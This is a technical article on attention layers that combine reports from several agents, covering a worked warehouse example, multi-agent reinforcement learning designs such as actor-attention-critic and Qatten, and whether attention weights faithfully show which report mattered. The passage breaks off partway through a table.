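# Attention Layers That Combine Reports from Several Agents, and Whether Their Weights Show What Mattered

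## What an attention layer over reports does, and what its weights are said to show

An attention layer is a part of a neural network that combines several inputs into a weighted average, computing new weights for each case. The inputs can be reports from several agents. An agent here is any source that produces a report, such as a trained model, a language model or a person. People often take the weights to show whose report mattered.

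Suppose three agents at a warehouse report on whether an incoming shipment is faulty. An image model examines photographs of the pallet, a program reads the temperature and shock logger from the lorry, and a clerk checks the supplier's papers. The image model reports a fault and the other two report none. A single system must use the three reports to decide whether to hold the shipment.

### Equal, fixed and case-by-case weights

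The simplest rule is a majority vote, in which two agents outvote one and the shipment goes out. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), on combining the answers of several language models, objects that a vote gives every agent the same weight and so ignores differences in ability. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) points out that voting amplifies the error when only a minority has the right answer. The main argument for equal weights, for which Karthikeyan, Bid and Pan (2026) cite 1989 work by Clemen in *FACTS-MAS*, is that an equal average depends less on any one model. Equal weights also don't have to be estimated, which avoids estimation error.

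Fixed weights come from the agents' past records, an idea that in forecasting goes back to Bates and Granger in 1969. For yes-or-no questions, the rule in *Beyond Majority Voting* sets each agent's weight to the logarithm of its odds of being right. If the image model is right 90% of the time and the other two agents are each right 60% of the time, the weights are about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the image model's answer prevails even when the other two both disagree with it.

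Using such weights assumes that the agents' relative accuracy stays constant. Karthikeyan and colleagues partly relax this assumption in a system whose agents forecast weekly housing inventory in 15 American metropolitan areas. They let the weights differ between market regimes, but only where a regime has at least 13 distinct weeks of validation data, because each added condition leaves fewer observations for estimating the weights. At four weeks, the combined forecast had about half the error of a naive forecast (2.12% compared with 4.19%), but it did no better than a single well-chosen smoothing model.

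A fixed weight is a compromise across cases that may have little in common. Photographs show almost nothing of a pallet wrapped in black film, and the temperature log matters for fish but hardly at all for bricks. Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a football defender, who has to watch the player with the ball and any nearby attackers but can mostly ignore the opposing goalkeeper. Setting weights separately for each case is meant to capture these differences. *OverdoseMoE* (2026), a system that predicts the risk of opioid overdose, includes all three schemes: equal weights for its three models, fixed weights of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and weights that vary for each patient with the models' confidence.

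Whether learned weights work better than equal ones depends on the task. Iqbal and Sha compared the two and found almost no difference in a navigation game with shared rewards (average rewards of −1.74 and −1.76). Equal weights did poorly in a second game, in which every blind "rover" depends on one "tower" and the pairs change from episode to episode. This is roughly what one would expect, since case-by-case weights are useful when the informative agent keeps changing.

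### From report to pooled output

A neural network called an *encoder* first turns each report into a vector, a list of numbers. The attention layer gives each vector a *score*, a single number for how well the report fits what the case requires. A function called *softmax* then converts the scores into positive *weights* that add up to 1, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer also turns each vector into a *value*, the content it passes on from that report. The weighted average of the values is the *pooled output*, and in the simplest design it is all that the rest of the network receives from the reports.

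Suppose each value in the warehouse example is a single number, positive for "hold" and negative for "release". The image model's value is 0.8, the logger program's is −0.5, and the clerk's is −0.6. Averaging them equally gives −0.1, so the shipment leaves, while the weights above give 0.36, so it stays. In real systems, a value is usually a vector, and another network turns the pooled output into a decision.

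Training normally includes no labels for which report deserves the weight. It adjusts the encoders, scores and values together to improve the final decisions, and the resulting weights are the ones that helped do so.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, devised the mechanism to translate English into French. Earlier neural translators had compressed the whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. The new system kept a vector for every English word and computed a new average of those vectors before producing each French word. The English words correspond to the agents' reports in the warehouse, and each French word corresponds to a new case. Trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the system scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations,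 compared with 17.82 for the older design. De Santana Correia and Colombini (2021), in *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning*, trace the mechanism's spread from language processing to computer vision, reinforcement learning and robotics.

### Three settings

The design closest to the warehouse is a small trained layer over separately encoded reports. *CoMMa* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for hospital boards that choose cancer treatments. In its liver-cancer version, four agents each receive one part of the patient's record: imaging features, transplant-network data, performance scores or laboratory results. A language model encodes each part, and a small network sets softmax weights over the agents for each patient and each possible treatment.

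When Wu and colleagues replaced the learned weights with equal ones, accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.683 with one of their language models. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because the dataset has only 116 patients, a quarter of them used for testing. AUC, which measures how well the system ranks cases whatever the cut-off, fell only from 0.711 to 0.693. The weights are also harder to interpret because each agent's vector takes in a summary of the other agents' vectors before the averaging. The weight on "laboratory results" therefore applies to a vector that already includes some information from the imaging.

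In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment, the attention layer sits between the agents. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an older design, CommNet, that averages incoming messages equally. In *TarMAC*, by Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), each sender attaches a short signature to its message, and the receiver weights the message by how well the signature matches the receiver's current needs.

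Iqbal and Sha placed their attention layer in the critic, a network that estimates during training how much reward the agents' actions will bring. The agents do not use the critic when they act after training. The attention weights therefore relate to the estimate of future reward and do not show whose reports an agent used when choosing an action.

Where the relevant information ends up can also vary. *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (2026) compares learned weights with equal ones and reports that learned weights made training more sample-efficient for a period. With equal weights, the multi-layer network that encodes the inputs compensated by building the relevant context into the vectors. The weights can therefore be equal even when the encoders have already selected the relevant information.

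In the third arrangement, a language model replaces the small layer, reading all the reports as one text and writing the answer. The word "attention" can mislead here. In *Attention-MoA* (2026), the step called semantic attention prompts a language model to judge the other models' suggestions and merge the reasonable ones. That language model has attention layers, but they work on fragments of words, in many places at once, and none of them produces one weight per report.

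Some systems add such weights by hand. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) computes a weight for each specialist model and writes it into the prompt of a reasoning model. Swapping two specialists' weights, with everything else unchanged, lowered the average AUC on heart-disease tasks from 0.798 to 0.758. The reasoning model evidently responds to the weights, but they are part of its input and don't show what it went on to use.

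### The claim that the weights show what mattered

The claim that attention weights show what mattered dates back to the introduction of the mechanism. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight "reflects the importance" of a source vector, and they printed grids of weights in which French words line up with their English originals, even where the word order differs. The grids look right to anyone who knows both languages, but that doesn't establish that they describe what the system relied on. Das and colleagues called their design "interpretable through predicted attention probabilities" because an observer can inspect which agent is sending what to whom.

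More recent papers sometimes make stronger claims. *Parameter-efficient Prompt Tuning of Vision Foundation Model With Adaptive Focal Loss* (2026) describes a system that screens for mild cognitive impairment by pooling three drawing tests, and states that the weight vector "reveals which drawing test most influenced the classification decision" for a given person. The word "influenced" makes this a causal claim, which is much stronger than saying the system "attended to" a test.

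Others who hold this view are more guarded. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained game-playing agents with attention over regions of the screen. They argued that the attention output directly shows what information an agent uses, but conceded that the attention maps may be incomplete. They also offered more convincing evidence than the maps. When they pasted an extra enemy fish into the picture at an unexpected place, the agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired.

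The weights are appealing because the layer computes them anyway, whereas removing each report in turn requires another run for every agent. They sum to 1, so they read like percentages. Each weight is also labeled with an agent's name, so a warehouse manager who sees "image model, 67%" seems to have an explanation already. Sometimes this reading appears to be correct. In the rover game, Iqbal and Sha plotted the weights for one rover and found that they concentrated on the tower it was paired with, though no training signal had identified that tower.

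*Importance is in your attention* (Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues, 2022) proposes using attention weights to measure the importance of road users around a self-driving car. These road users are the agents, and encoded tracks of their movements take the place of reports. A network combines the tracks by attention to predict where everyone, including the car, will go. Human labels of importance are expensive and subjective, and the paper argues that the attention weights naturally supply a measure without them.

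In 2,000 scenes from a driving dataset, Hazard and colleagues ranked the other road users by attention score, deleted one, and measured how far the car's predicted path moved. The correlation between score and movement was 0.477 for the top-ranked road user, 0.341 for the second and 0.211 for the third. When they deleted all the others at once and used the summed scores, the correlation was 0.200.

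These figures give the claim some support, but even the strongest correlation leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained. Most of the paths moved by less than 3 metres, while some outliers reached 20, and such outliers can strongly affect a correlation. The test also used the predicted path in place of the plan the car would have followed, so the result applies to the prediction network and may not hold for the planner.

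The study scored each road user by the length of the vector it adds to the sum, so the size of the content counted too, and the network has no softmax at that step. Strictly, then, the experiment did not test softmax weights. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes a measure that also accounts for direction, since a value can point against the output it helps to form.

### What depends on the claim

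If the warehouse system wrongly holds a shipment, an engineer who trusts the weights will start by checking the agent with the largest weight. A manager may use the weights to decide which agents to rely on next time, or how to divide credit for a good result. For the car, Hazard and colleagues suggest that a planner could handle low-scoring road users with coarser methods, which makes sense only if a low score means a small effect.

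Dropping an agent because its weight is low is probably the riskiest use of the weights. Karthikeyan and colleagues caution that such an agent has not necessarily failed, because its source may add little in the current domain, and that two agents may encode the same signal. Suppose the clerk and the logger program nearly always agree, and training has put most of their joint weight on the program. The clerk then looks dispensable, but the system would need the clerk's reports if the logger broke. A related problem arises when a system selects experts instead of averaging them. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) measures how often the system picks an expert separately from how sensitive the selection is to that expert's internal representation, because how often an expert is picked does not explain why the system prefers it.

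The doubt about all these uses is that a weight gives only a report's share of the average, while the decision also depends on what the report's value contains and on what the rest of the network does with the result. A report can therefore take most of the weight and leave the decision unchanged, and since 2019 researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain anything, in a debate that Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) survey in *Is Attention Explanation?*

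## Building the layer and computing the weights

The warehouse example can show the whole calculation. Agent A is the image model, B is the logger program and C is the clerk. A new shipment arrives, a pallet of chocolates in clear film. The photographs show a slight scuff on one box, the logger recorded several warm hours in the lorry, and the supplier's papers are in perfect order.

### From the reports to a decision

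The encoder turns each report into a vector. The layer multiplies this vector by one learned matrix to get the report's *key*, which it uses for matching, and by another to get the value. The layer also uses a *query*, a vector that represents what the case requires. Here a small network computes the query from the delivery record, which lists the goods and their packaging.

The score measures how well a key fits the query. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, list several formulas for it, including these two:

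Additive: s_i = w · tanh(W₁q + W₂k_i + b)

Scaled dot product: s_i = (q · k_i) / √d

The additive score, which Bahdanau and colleagues used for translation, comes from a small network that takes the query q and the key k_i together as input. Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors w and b, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. For the dot product, the layer multiplies the query and the key component by component and adds the results.

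Dividing by √d, where d is the number of components in each vector, keeps the scores from growing too large. If the components of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without the division, 64 components would give a standard deviation of 8, and softmax would usually put nearly all the weight on one report. Training would then slow down because small changes to the scores would have almost no effect on the weights. Brauwers and Frasincar describe the choice of formula as mostly a matter of experiment, though the dot product takes less computation, a difference that hardly matters with three reports.

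Suppose the keys of A, B and C are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0), and the query for chocolates in clear film is (2, 1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights:

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would not change them. A score that is 1 higher than another always gets a weight about 2.72 times as large.

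Let the values be 0.1 for A, 2 for B and −3 for C, with positive again meaning "hold". The pooled output is

o = Σ a_i v_i = 0.067 + 0.489 − 0.270 = 0.286

This is positive, so the shipment stays. To report a probability, the system can pass o through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−o)), which gives 57% for "hold".

Now suppose the next pallet holds bricks, and the agents return the same three reports. Warmth doesn't harm bricks, but the certificate of their strength is in the papers, so the query becomes (1, 0, 2, 0) and the weights change.

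| Agent | Value | Score, chocolates | Weight | Score, bricks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (image model) | 0.1 | 2 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.245 |
| B (logger program) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.090 |
| C (clerk) | −3 | 0 | 0.090 | 2 | 0.665 |
| Pooled output | | | 0.286 | | −1.791 |

The bricks leave the warehouse. No fixed set of weights could have held one pallet and released the other on identical reports.

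### How training moves the scores

Training computes a *loss*, which measures how far the decision is from the correct answer, and adjusts every learned number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The effect on the scores depends on how the pooled output changes with each score.

When s_i rises slightly, a_i rises at the rate a_i(1 − a_i), and every other weight a_j falls at the rate a_i a_j. Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up gives

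∂o/∂s_i = a_i v_i − a_i Σ_j a_j v_j = a_i(v_i − o)

Raising a report's score therefore raises the pooled output only if the report's value is above the current average. For the chocolates, the derivatives are −0.124 for A, 0.419 for B and −0.296 for C. If "hold" is correct, training will lower A's score even though A leans toward "hold", because A's value of 0.1 is below the average of 0.286 and moving weight from A to B would raise the output. If "release" is correct, training will move each score in the opposite direction, so A's score will rise even though A leans toward "hold".

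The usual loss for yes-or-no decisions is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. With this loss, a step of size 1 applied directly to the scores changes them to 1.947, 1.180 and −0.127. The weights become 0.629, 0.292 and 0.079, and the pooled output rises to 0.410. In a real layer, the step changes the matrices that produce the scores, so a correction for one pallet also shifts the scores for other pallets.

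The same training step also changes the values. The derivative of o with respect to v_i is a_i, so the report with the largest weight has its value changed the most. A's value would rise from 0.1 to about 0.39. Training reduces A's weight while making A's value more useful, and either change lowers the loss.

The loss contains no term for relevance. For the chocolates, equal weights with values of 0.20, 1.47 and −0.81 would produce the same pooled output as the weights above, and therefore the same loss, so training on this case does not favor either version. Relevance can still affect the weights indirectly, because giving weight to useless reports tends to make decisions worse, but the size of this effect depends on the task and the rest of the network.

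### Actor-attention-critic

Iqbal and Sha built a layer of this kind for reinforcement learning in 2018. Their design, actor-attention-critic, is by now history, and researchers use it mainly as a baseline or a starting point. In agent i's critic, a one-layer network encodes the agent's observation and action as a vector e_i. The layer computes a query from e_i and a key and a value from the vector of every other agent, then averages the values:

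x_i = Σ_{j≠i} a_j v_j

A two-layer network predicts the reward from e_i and x_i. The attention layer has four *attention heads* that run in parallel, each with its own matrices and weights, and the critic joins their outputs end to end. The critic judges an action by comparing its predicted reward with the average predicted reward over all the actions the agent might have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed.

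Because e_i reaches the prediction network directly, the attention weights divide up only the information from the other agents. They add up to 1 even if the critic could predict just as well without that information.

Rover-Tower, the rover game described earlier, pairs four rovers with four towers. Each tower can see its rover and the rover's destination, and can send the rover one of five signals. The pair loses more reward the farther the rover is from its destination.

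Iqbal and Sha trained each method six times. Agents that learned without any information about the others did poorly in this game, as did the version with equal weights. Another critic, MADDPG, joins all observations and actions into one long input. It did well with eight agents but got worse as Iqbal and Sha added more, while the attention critic's performance held steady. MADDPG's success with eight agents suggests that the critic needed to tell the towers apart, which an equal average prevents. Attention lets the critic tell them apart using a vector whose length does not grow with the number of agents.

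In a treasure-collecting game with partly shared rewards, the attention critic's lead over an improved MADDPG grew from 17% with four agents to 98% with eight and 208% with twelve. Equal weights were also competitive in that game, so much of the gain probably came from pooling itself rather than from the learned weights.

In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025) also put attention in the actor, the network that chooses the actions, so that the weights affect what the players do in a three-a-side football simulation. They stopped each agent's original vector from bypassing the actor's attention layer, to force the actor to rely on that layer. Their system won more often than actor-attention-critic, but the older method learned so slowly that they never advanced it to the training stages with league play,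 which they acknowledge limits the comparison.

*A-MADiff* (2026) uses an attention critic to schedule computing tasks across a mobile network. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) drops learned weights and gives each critic information from only the k nearest agents. This takes less computation and keeps the input size fixed, but it assumes that nearby agents are the informative ones. If a rover depended on a tower at the far end of the map, its critic would not receive the tower's information.

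### Qatten

Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020) devised Qatten, which averages agents' estimates of value, for cooperative games. The agents are units in StarCraft battles, and each has a network that estimates Q_i, the value of an action given what that unit has seen and done. The reward goes to the team as a whole, so training needs a rule for combining these estimates into a team estimate, Q_tot. An older method, VDN, adds them. Another, QMIX, passes them through a network in which Q_tot never falls when a single Q_i rises. As a result, if each unit chooses the action with its own highest Q_i, the choices together maximise Q_tot.

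Yang and colleagues compute the query from the state of the whole battlefield, which is available only during training, and each key from one unit's position, health, weapon cooldown and, where it varies, type. The value is the number Q_i itself, as in the warehouse, where each value was also a single number. With four heads, the formula is

Q_tot = c(s) + Σ_h w_h Σ_i a_{i,h} Q_i

Here a_{i,h} is the weight of unit i in head h. The nonnegative head weights w_h and the constant c(s) depend on the battlefield state s. The basic version leaves out the w_h. Yang and colleagues added them for the hardest battles because a plain weighted average keeps Q_tot within narrow bounds.

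The weights in this formula are unusually informative because the total coefficient on Q_i, Σ_h w_h a_{i,h}, is exactly the rate at which Q_tot changes with Q_i. This equality fails in many other layers, where a further network processes the pooled output. It also fails in a variant of Qatten in which Yang and colleagues included Q_i in the key, because changing Q_i then changes the weights too. In that variant, non-negative weights alone do not guarantee that Q_tot rises with Q_i.

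Yang and colleagues prove that Q_tot is approximately a weighted sum of the Q_i near the best joint action, but the proof assumes that actions vary continuously. StarCraft units choose from a discrete list, such as moving north or attacking a given enemy, so the theoretical argument for the formula is weaker than it looks.

In the original tests, Qatten usually did better than both older methods, QMIX and VDN. Its median win rate was 74% on a map with five marines against six, compared with 63% for each of the others. On a map with 64 small enemies, it won 65%, compared with 45% for QMIX and 19% for VDN. On a third map, Qatten won 97% and QMIX 62%. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to the need to concentrate on the 4 units out of 24 that decide the battle. This explanation is doubtful, since VDN, which simply adds the agents' values, won 90% there, and agents trained independently, with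 no mixing, won 97%.

Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) then gave all the methods the same tuning in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. On average across the harder maps, QMIX won 94.9% of games, Qatten 92.7% and VDN 91.2%. Most of Qatten's original advantage over QMIX seems to have come from details such as the choice of optimizer. Case-by-case weights still helped on one difficult map with two types of unit, where Qatten won 62% of games and VDN 43%, but QMIX won 75%.

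Yang and colleagues also plotted the weights. Among the five marines, who all do the same job, the weights were nearly equal until late in the battle, when the only survivor received the most weight. On the difficult map with two types of unit, the weights varied much more, and one head gave more weight to units that had just fired. These patterns make sense to anyone who knows the game, but that version of Qatten won only 16% of its battles on the difficult map, so the plot for that map mostly shows a losing strategy.

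Qatten is now routinely listed among mixing methods. Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues (2025) include it in *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* alongside later designs that draw on game theory or on the agents' internal states. *QLLM* (2025) restates its formula and discusses whether such a mixing network is needed at all.

*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct successor, ACTS, in which three language-model agents with different roles choose in each round whether to send messages, request them or stay silent. During training, a mixer of the same form as Qatten's combines the estimated values of these choices. Its keys also describe who is connected to whom.

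Replacing this mixer with QMIX lowered average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 75.01% to 71.83% with one underlying model and from 69.43% to 63.24% with another. Both lower figures match, to two decimal places, the scores of a competing system that also lacks the learned choice of partners, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the mixer.

### Choices in the design

**What the query contains.** The query can describe the agent that needs the information, as in Rover-Tower, or the whole situation, as in Qatten. It can also be absent, as in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018), which scores each input from its own vector alone. Omitting the query leaves fewer numbers to learn, and it is adequate when a report itself shows how useful it is, as a blurred photograph does. It would fail in the example of the chocolates and the bricks,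 because the reports were identical and only the goods differed.

In the simplest design, the query affects the decision only through the weights. If all three agents report "hold" with the same value, no query can change the result. A designer who wants the delivery record to affect the decision directly must also pass it to the decision network.

If the layer's input doesn't identify which agent sent each report, two agents that send identical reports receive identical scores, even if one of them is usually wrong. Li and colleagues tested a related kind of input by removing the vectors that mark each agent's role. Accuracy fell from 75.01% to 73.40% and from 69.43% to 67.10%, although the agents' prompts still differed by role.

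With an identity label, the layer may learn little more than a fixed ranking of the agents. It would then keep giving the image model a high weight after a software update had ruined it, and it would have learned nothing about a newly added agent. Leaving out the label doesn't always hide an agent's identity, since a separate encoder for each agent can reveal it just as well.

An attention layer with one head gives each agent's report a single weight. With several heads, one head can weight reports by signs of damage and another by bad paperwork, but each report then has a separate weight from each head. In Qatten, the head weights provide a correct way to combine the heads into a single coefficient for each agent. In actor-attention-critic, the next network processes each head's output differently, so a plain average of a report's four weights has no clear meaning. With few reports and a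 small training set, one head is the safer starting point if anyone intends to interpret the weights.

**Softmax or exact zeros.** Softmax gives every report some weight. Sparsemax, an alternative, subtracts a common threshold from the scores and sets any negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining weights add up to 1. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 become weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, while softmax would give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A report with a weight of exactly zero adds nothing to the average, which is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.02 on a very large value. However, that report's score and value then receive no training signal from that case.

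Hard attention draws a single report at random, using the weights as probabilities. Brauwers and Frasincar note that ordinary gradient training doesn't work through such a draw, so designers have to use sampling or reinforcement learning.

Other systems compute soft weights and then apply a cut-off. In one setting of ACTS, an agent writes only to partners whose weight is above the mean. With two partners, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 select the same partner as 0.99 and 0.01. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a fixed threshold to pick out the agents whose actions belong together. The effect of a fixed threshold depends on the number of agents. With equal weights over five agents, each weight is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 selects everyone and 0.25 selects no one.

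**Whether reports exchange information before pooling.** Sometimes one report makes sense only alongside another. A warm lorry is alarming if the papers list chocolates and harmless if they list bricks. If the encoders exchange information before pooling, the logger's vector can reflect the type of goods, and decisions may improve. But the weight on the logger then applies to a mixture of reports, as in the cancer system described earlier. A later section on correcting the weights addresses this problem. In this example, giving the encoders the type of goods as part of the case would bring the same benefit without mixing the reports.

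### Near-uniform weights, collapse and entropy

The layer can fail in two ways before anyone tries to interpret its weights. It may give every agent nearly the same weight in every case, or it may give one agent almost all the weight regardless of the case.

The derivative a_i(v_i − o) helps explain both why weights stay near uniform and why they collapse onto one agent. Scores usually start out close together. If the agents mostly agree, every v_i is close to o, so the scores barely change and the weights stay near uniform. Collapse can reinforce itself because the agent with the largest weight receives the largest corrections to its value, becomes more useful, and may then receive even more weight. Once its weight is close to 1, its v_i − o is close to 0, and the other agents' a_i are also close to 0. All the derivatives are then tiny, which makes the collapse hard to reverse.

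*Entropy* measures how evenly the weights are spread:

H = −Σ a_i ln a_i

The entropy H of the weights is 0 when one agent has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when n agents have equal weights. For the chocolates, H is 0.832, about 76% of the maximum of 1.099 for three agents. Dividing H by its maximum makes systems with different numbers of agents comparable.

Iqbal and Sha plotted the entropy of each head during training. In Rover-Tower, each rover came to use a different combination of the four heads, which suits a game where every pair has its own reward. In the treasure game, where the agents share rewards, they all used the heads in much the same way.

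*Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railways Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same diagnostic to actor-attention-critic agents that set ticket prices. In a scenario with only business travellers, the weights were uniform, and the paper concludes that the layer had failed to find meaningful interactions. When students were added, the weights became more focused and the system outperformed random pricing. The reported entropy is an average over four heads, so it can hide a focused one. If one head puts all its weight on a single agent and the other three are uniform, the average is still 75% of the maximum.

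Averaging over cases causes a similar problem. Low entropy in each case is what a designer hopes for in Rover-Tower, but it is also what a collapsed layer produces. To separate them, one can compute the entropy of each case and average the results, then average the weights over all cases and compute the entropy of that average. With three agents, the figures look like this:

| Behaviour of the layer | Average entropy per case | Entropy of the averaged weights |
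|---|---|---|
| Equal weights in every case | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.98 on agent A in every case | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.98 on one agent, a different one from case to case | 0.11 | 1.10 |

The gap between the columns measures how much the weights depend on the case. If it is close to zero, fixed weights would probably work as well, and the layer would add complexity without improving the results.

Neither pattern proves that the system works badly. Equal weights were reasonable for Qatten's interchangeable marines, and in the other railway study, described earlier, the encoders had already selected the relevant information. One agent may also be the best in every case. A useful check is to train a second version with equal weights, as Iqbal and Sha did, and compare the decisions. Entropy also doesn't show which agent has the weight, so a rover's critic that concentrated on the wrong tower would have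 entropy as low as one that concentrated on the right tower.

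## Deciding what relevance means before reading the weights

When we say that a rover's critic concentrated on the wrong tower, we are relying on the rules of the game, which pair each rover with one tower. "This report was relevant" can likewise mean that the rules connect the report to the agent receiving it, but people also use the phrase to make four other claims, and each claim helps with a different decision. The table applies all five to the logger program's report on the chocolates.

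| Meaning | Question about the logger program | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is the program usually right? | Which agents to keep, repair or replace |
| Dependence | Would the output have changed with a different report, or none? | Where to look for the cause of a wrong decision |
| Credit | How much of the result is due to this report, given the others? | How to divide a payment or a reward |
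| Task relevance | Does warmth matter for chocolates? | Whether the layer has learned the task |
| Plausibility | Do people find it sensible to rely on the logger here? | How to present the decision to them |

The answers can point to different agents. The image model has the best record of the three, at 90% in the earlier example. But the decision on the chocolates depended on the logger program, because the system would have released the pallet without that report and would still have held it without the image model's report. Warmth also damages chocolates regardless of what the system decides. A manager looking at a photograph of the scuffed box may still find it natural that the image model has the largest weight.

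When reports overlap, one can deserve credit even if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the logger program and the clerk both report a fault that either could have established alone, removing either one changes nothing, but it would be odd to give neither any credit. Shapley values, a method from game theory, credit both by averaging each report's effect over the different groups of reports it could join.

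In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that research on explaining AI systems has produced methods faster than definitions. They think this helped prolong the dispute over attention, because tests that measured different properties gave conflicting results. They recommend first stating what an explanation is for and who will use it. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small, but the respondents had direct experience of the methods.

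### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

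Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model. They also reject comparing explanations with answers that humans have marked as correct, since an explanation must account for the model's mistakes too. Suppose the system holds a pallet of bricks because the lorry was warm. A faithful explanation must name the logger program, even though a sensible inspector would have looked at the papers. Agreement with the inspector is evidence of faithfulness only in special cases, such as when experimenters design a task in which only one report contains the answer.

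They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given task or kind of input, rather than as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. The warehouse weights, for example, might be a good guide for pallets in clear film but a poor one for pallets in black film.

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured both qualities in the same model. The model classifies one party's attitude towards another, so in "I respect my collaborator" the word "respect" indicates the attitude. Zhong and colleagues added a loss term that pushed the attention weights towards words that annotators had marked. Crowd workers compared weights trained this way with ordinary ones about 700 times on MPQA, a collection of news text. They preferred the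 weights trained with the added term in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary ones in 18.0%, and the rest were draws.

To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one whose absence most reduced the model's confidence. They then ranked the words from largest weight to smallest. With the weights that people preferred, the most influential word ranked about 17th on average, and the words above it held 0.688 of the total weight. Zhong and colleagues take 0.5 as the chance level and conclude that the weights were plausible but not faithful.

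"Worse than chance" probably overstates the result. When weights are uneven, going down the list gives an average above 0.5 even if the weights are unrelated to influence. With weights of 0.7, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, the average is 0.625 if each of the four words is equally likely to be the influential one. Still, the weights that people preferred were clearly a poor guide to what the model relied on.

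The same training worked on a second collection, GFBF, where annotators had marked fewer than two words per sentence on average. When the model's prediction was correct, the influential word rose from about eighth place to second. Training on 100 marked examples worked nearly as well as training on the full set. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer markings in MPQA included words the model did not need. Training the weights on human judgement can therefore make them faithful, but people's approval of the resulting weights doesn't show that they are faithful.

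Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes a further quality, *utility*, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested something close to this. They showed 180 people with no background in the field an image classifier's predictions on photographs of birds, then asked them to judge which images the classifier would get right.

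Some participants had also seen heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that counted most. They did not do significantly better than those who had seen no explanation. Participants did better after seeing which concepts had mattered, such as stripes, or what change to the image would have led to a different answer.

Despite the paper's title, none of these heat maps came from an attention layer. The classifier was an ordinary image network, and Akula and Zhu made the maps with five other methods, such as tracing gradients or altering parts of the image. They assumed, based on earlier studies, that the maps were faithful. Their result therefore applies to attention weights only by analogy. The analogy is that a manager may learn correctly which report counted and still be unable to predict the system's errors.

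An explanation can also help users without reflecting the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights because they could tell when the model was wrong.

### Weight and contribution

"How the model reached its decision" is hard to test as it stands. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness by two testable conditions. *Agreement* requires the explanation's scores to predict the effects of interventions on the model, within a stated tolerance. *Validity* requires the interventions to be of a kind that training prepared the model for. If the warehouse system always had three reports in training, its response to two may be an artefact of unfamiliar input.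 Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trains its own language model to meet these conditions, but anyone can apply the definition to other systems.

By this definition, a weight is faithful only with respect to a particular intervention. The weights perfectly predict the effect of a small change in a value that leaves the scores alone, since the derivative of the pooled output with respect to v_i is a_i. Setting v_i to zero instead lowers the output by a_i v_i, which is the report's *contribution*, and the weights are a bad guide to that:

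| Agent | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (image model) | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
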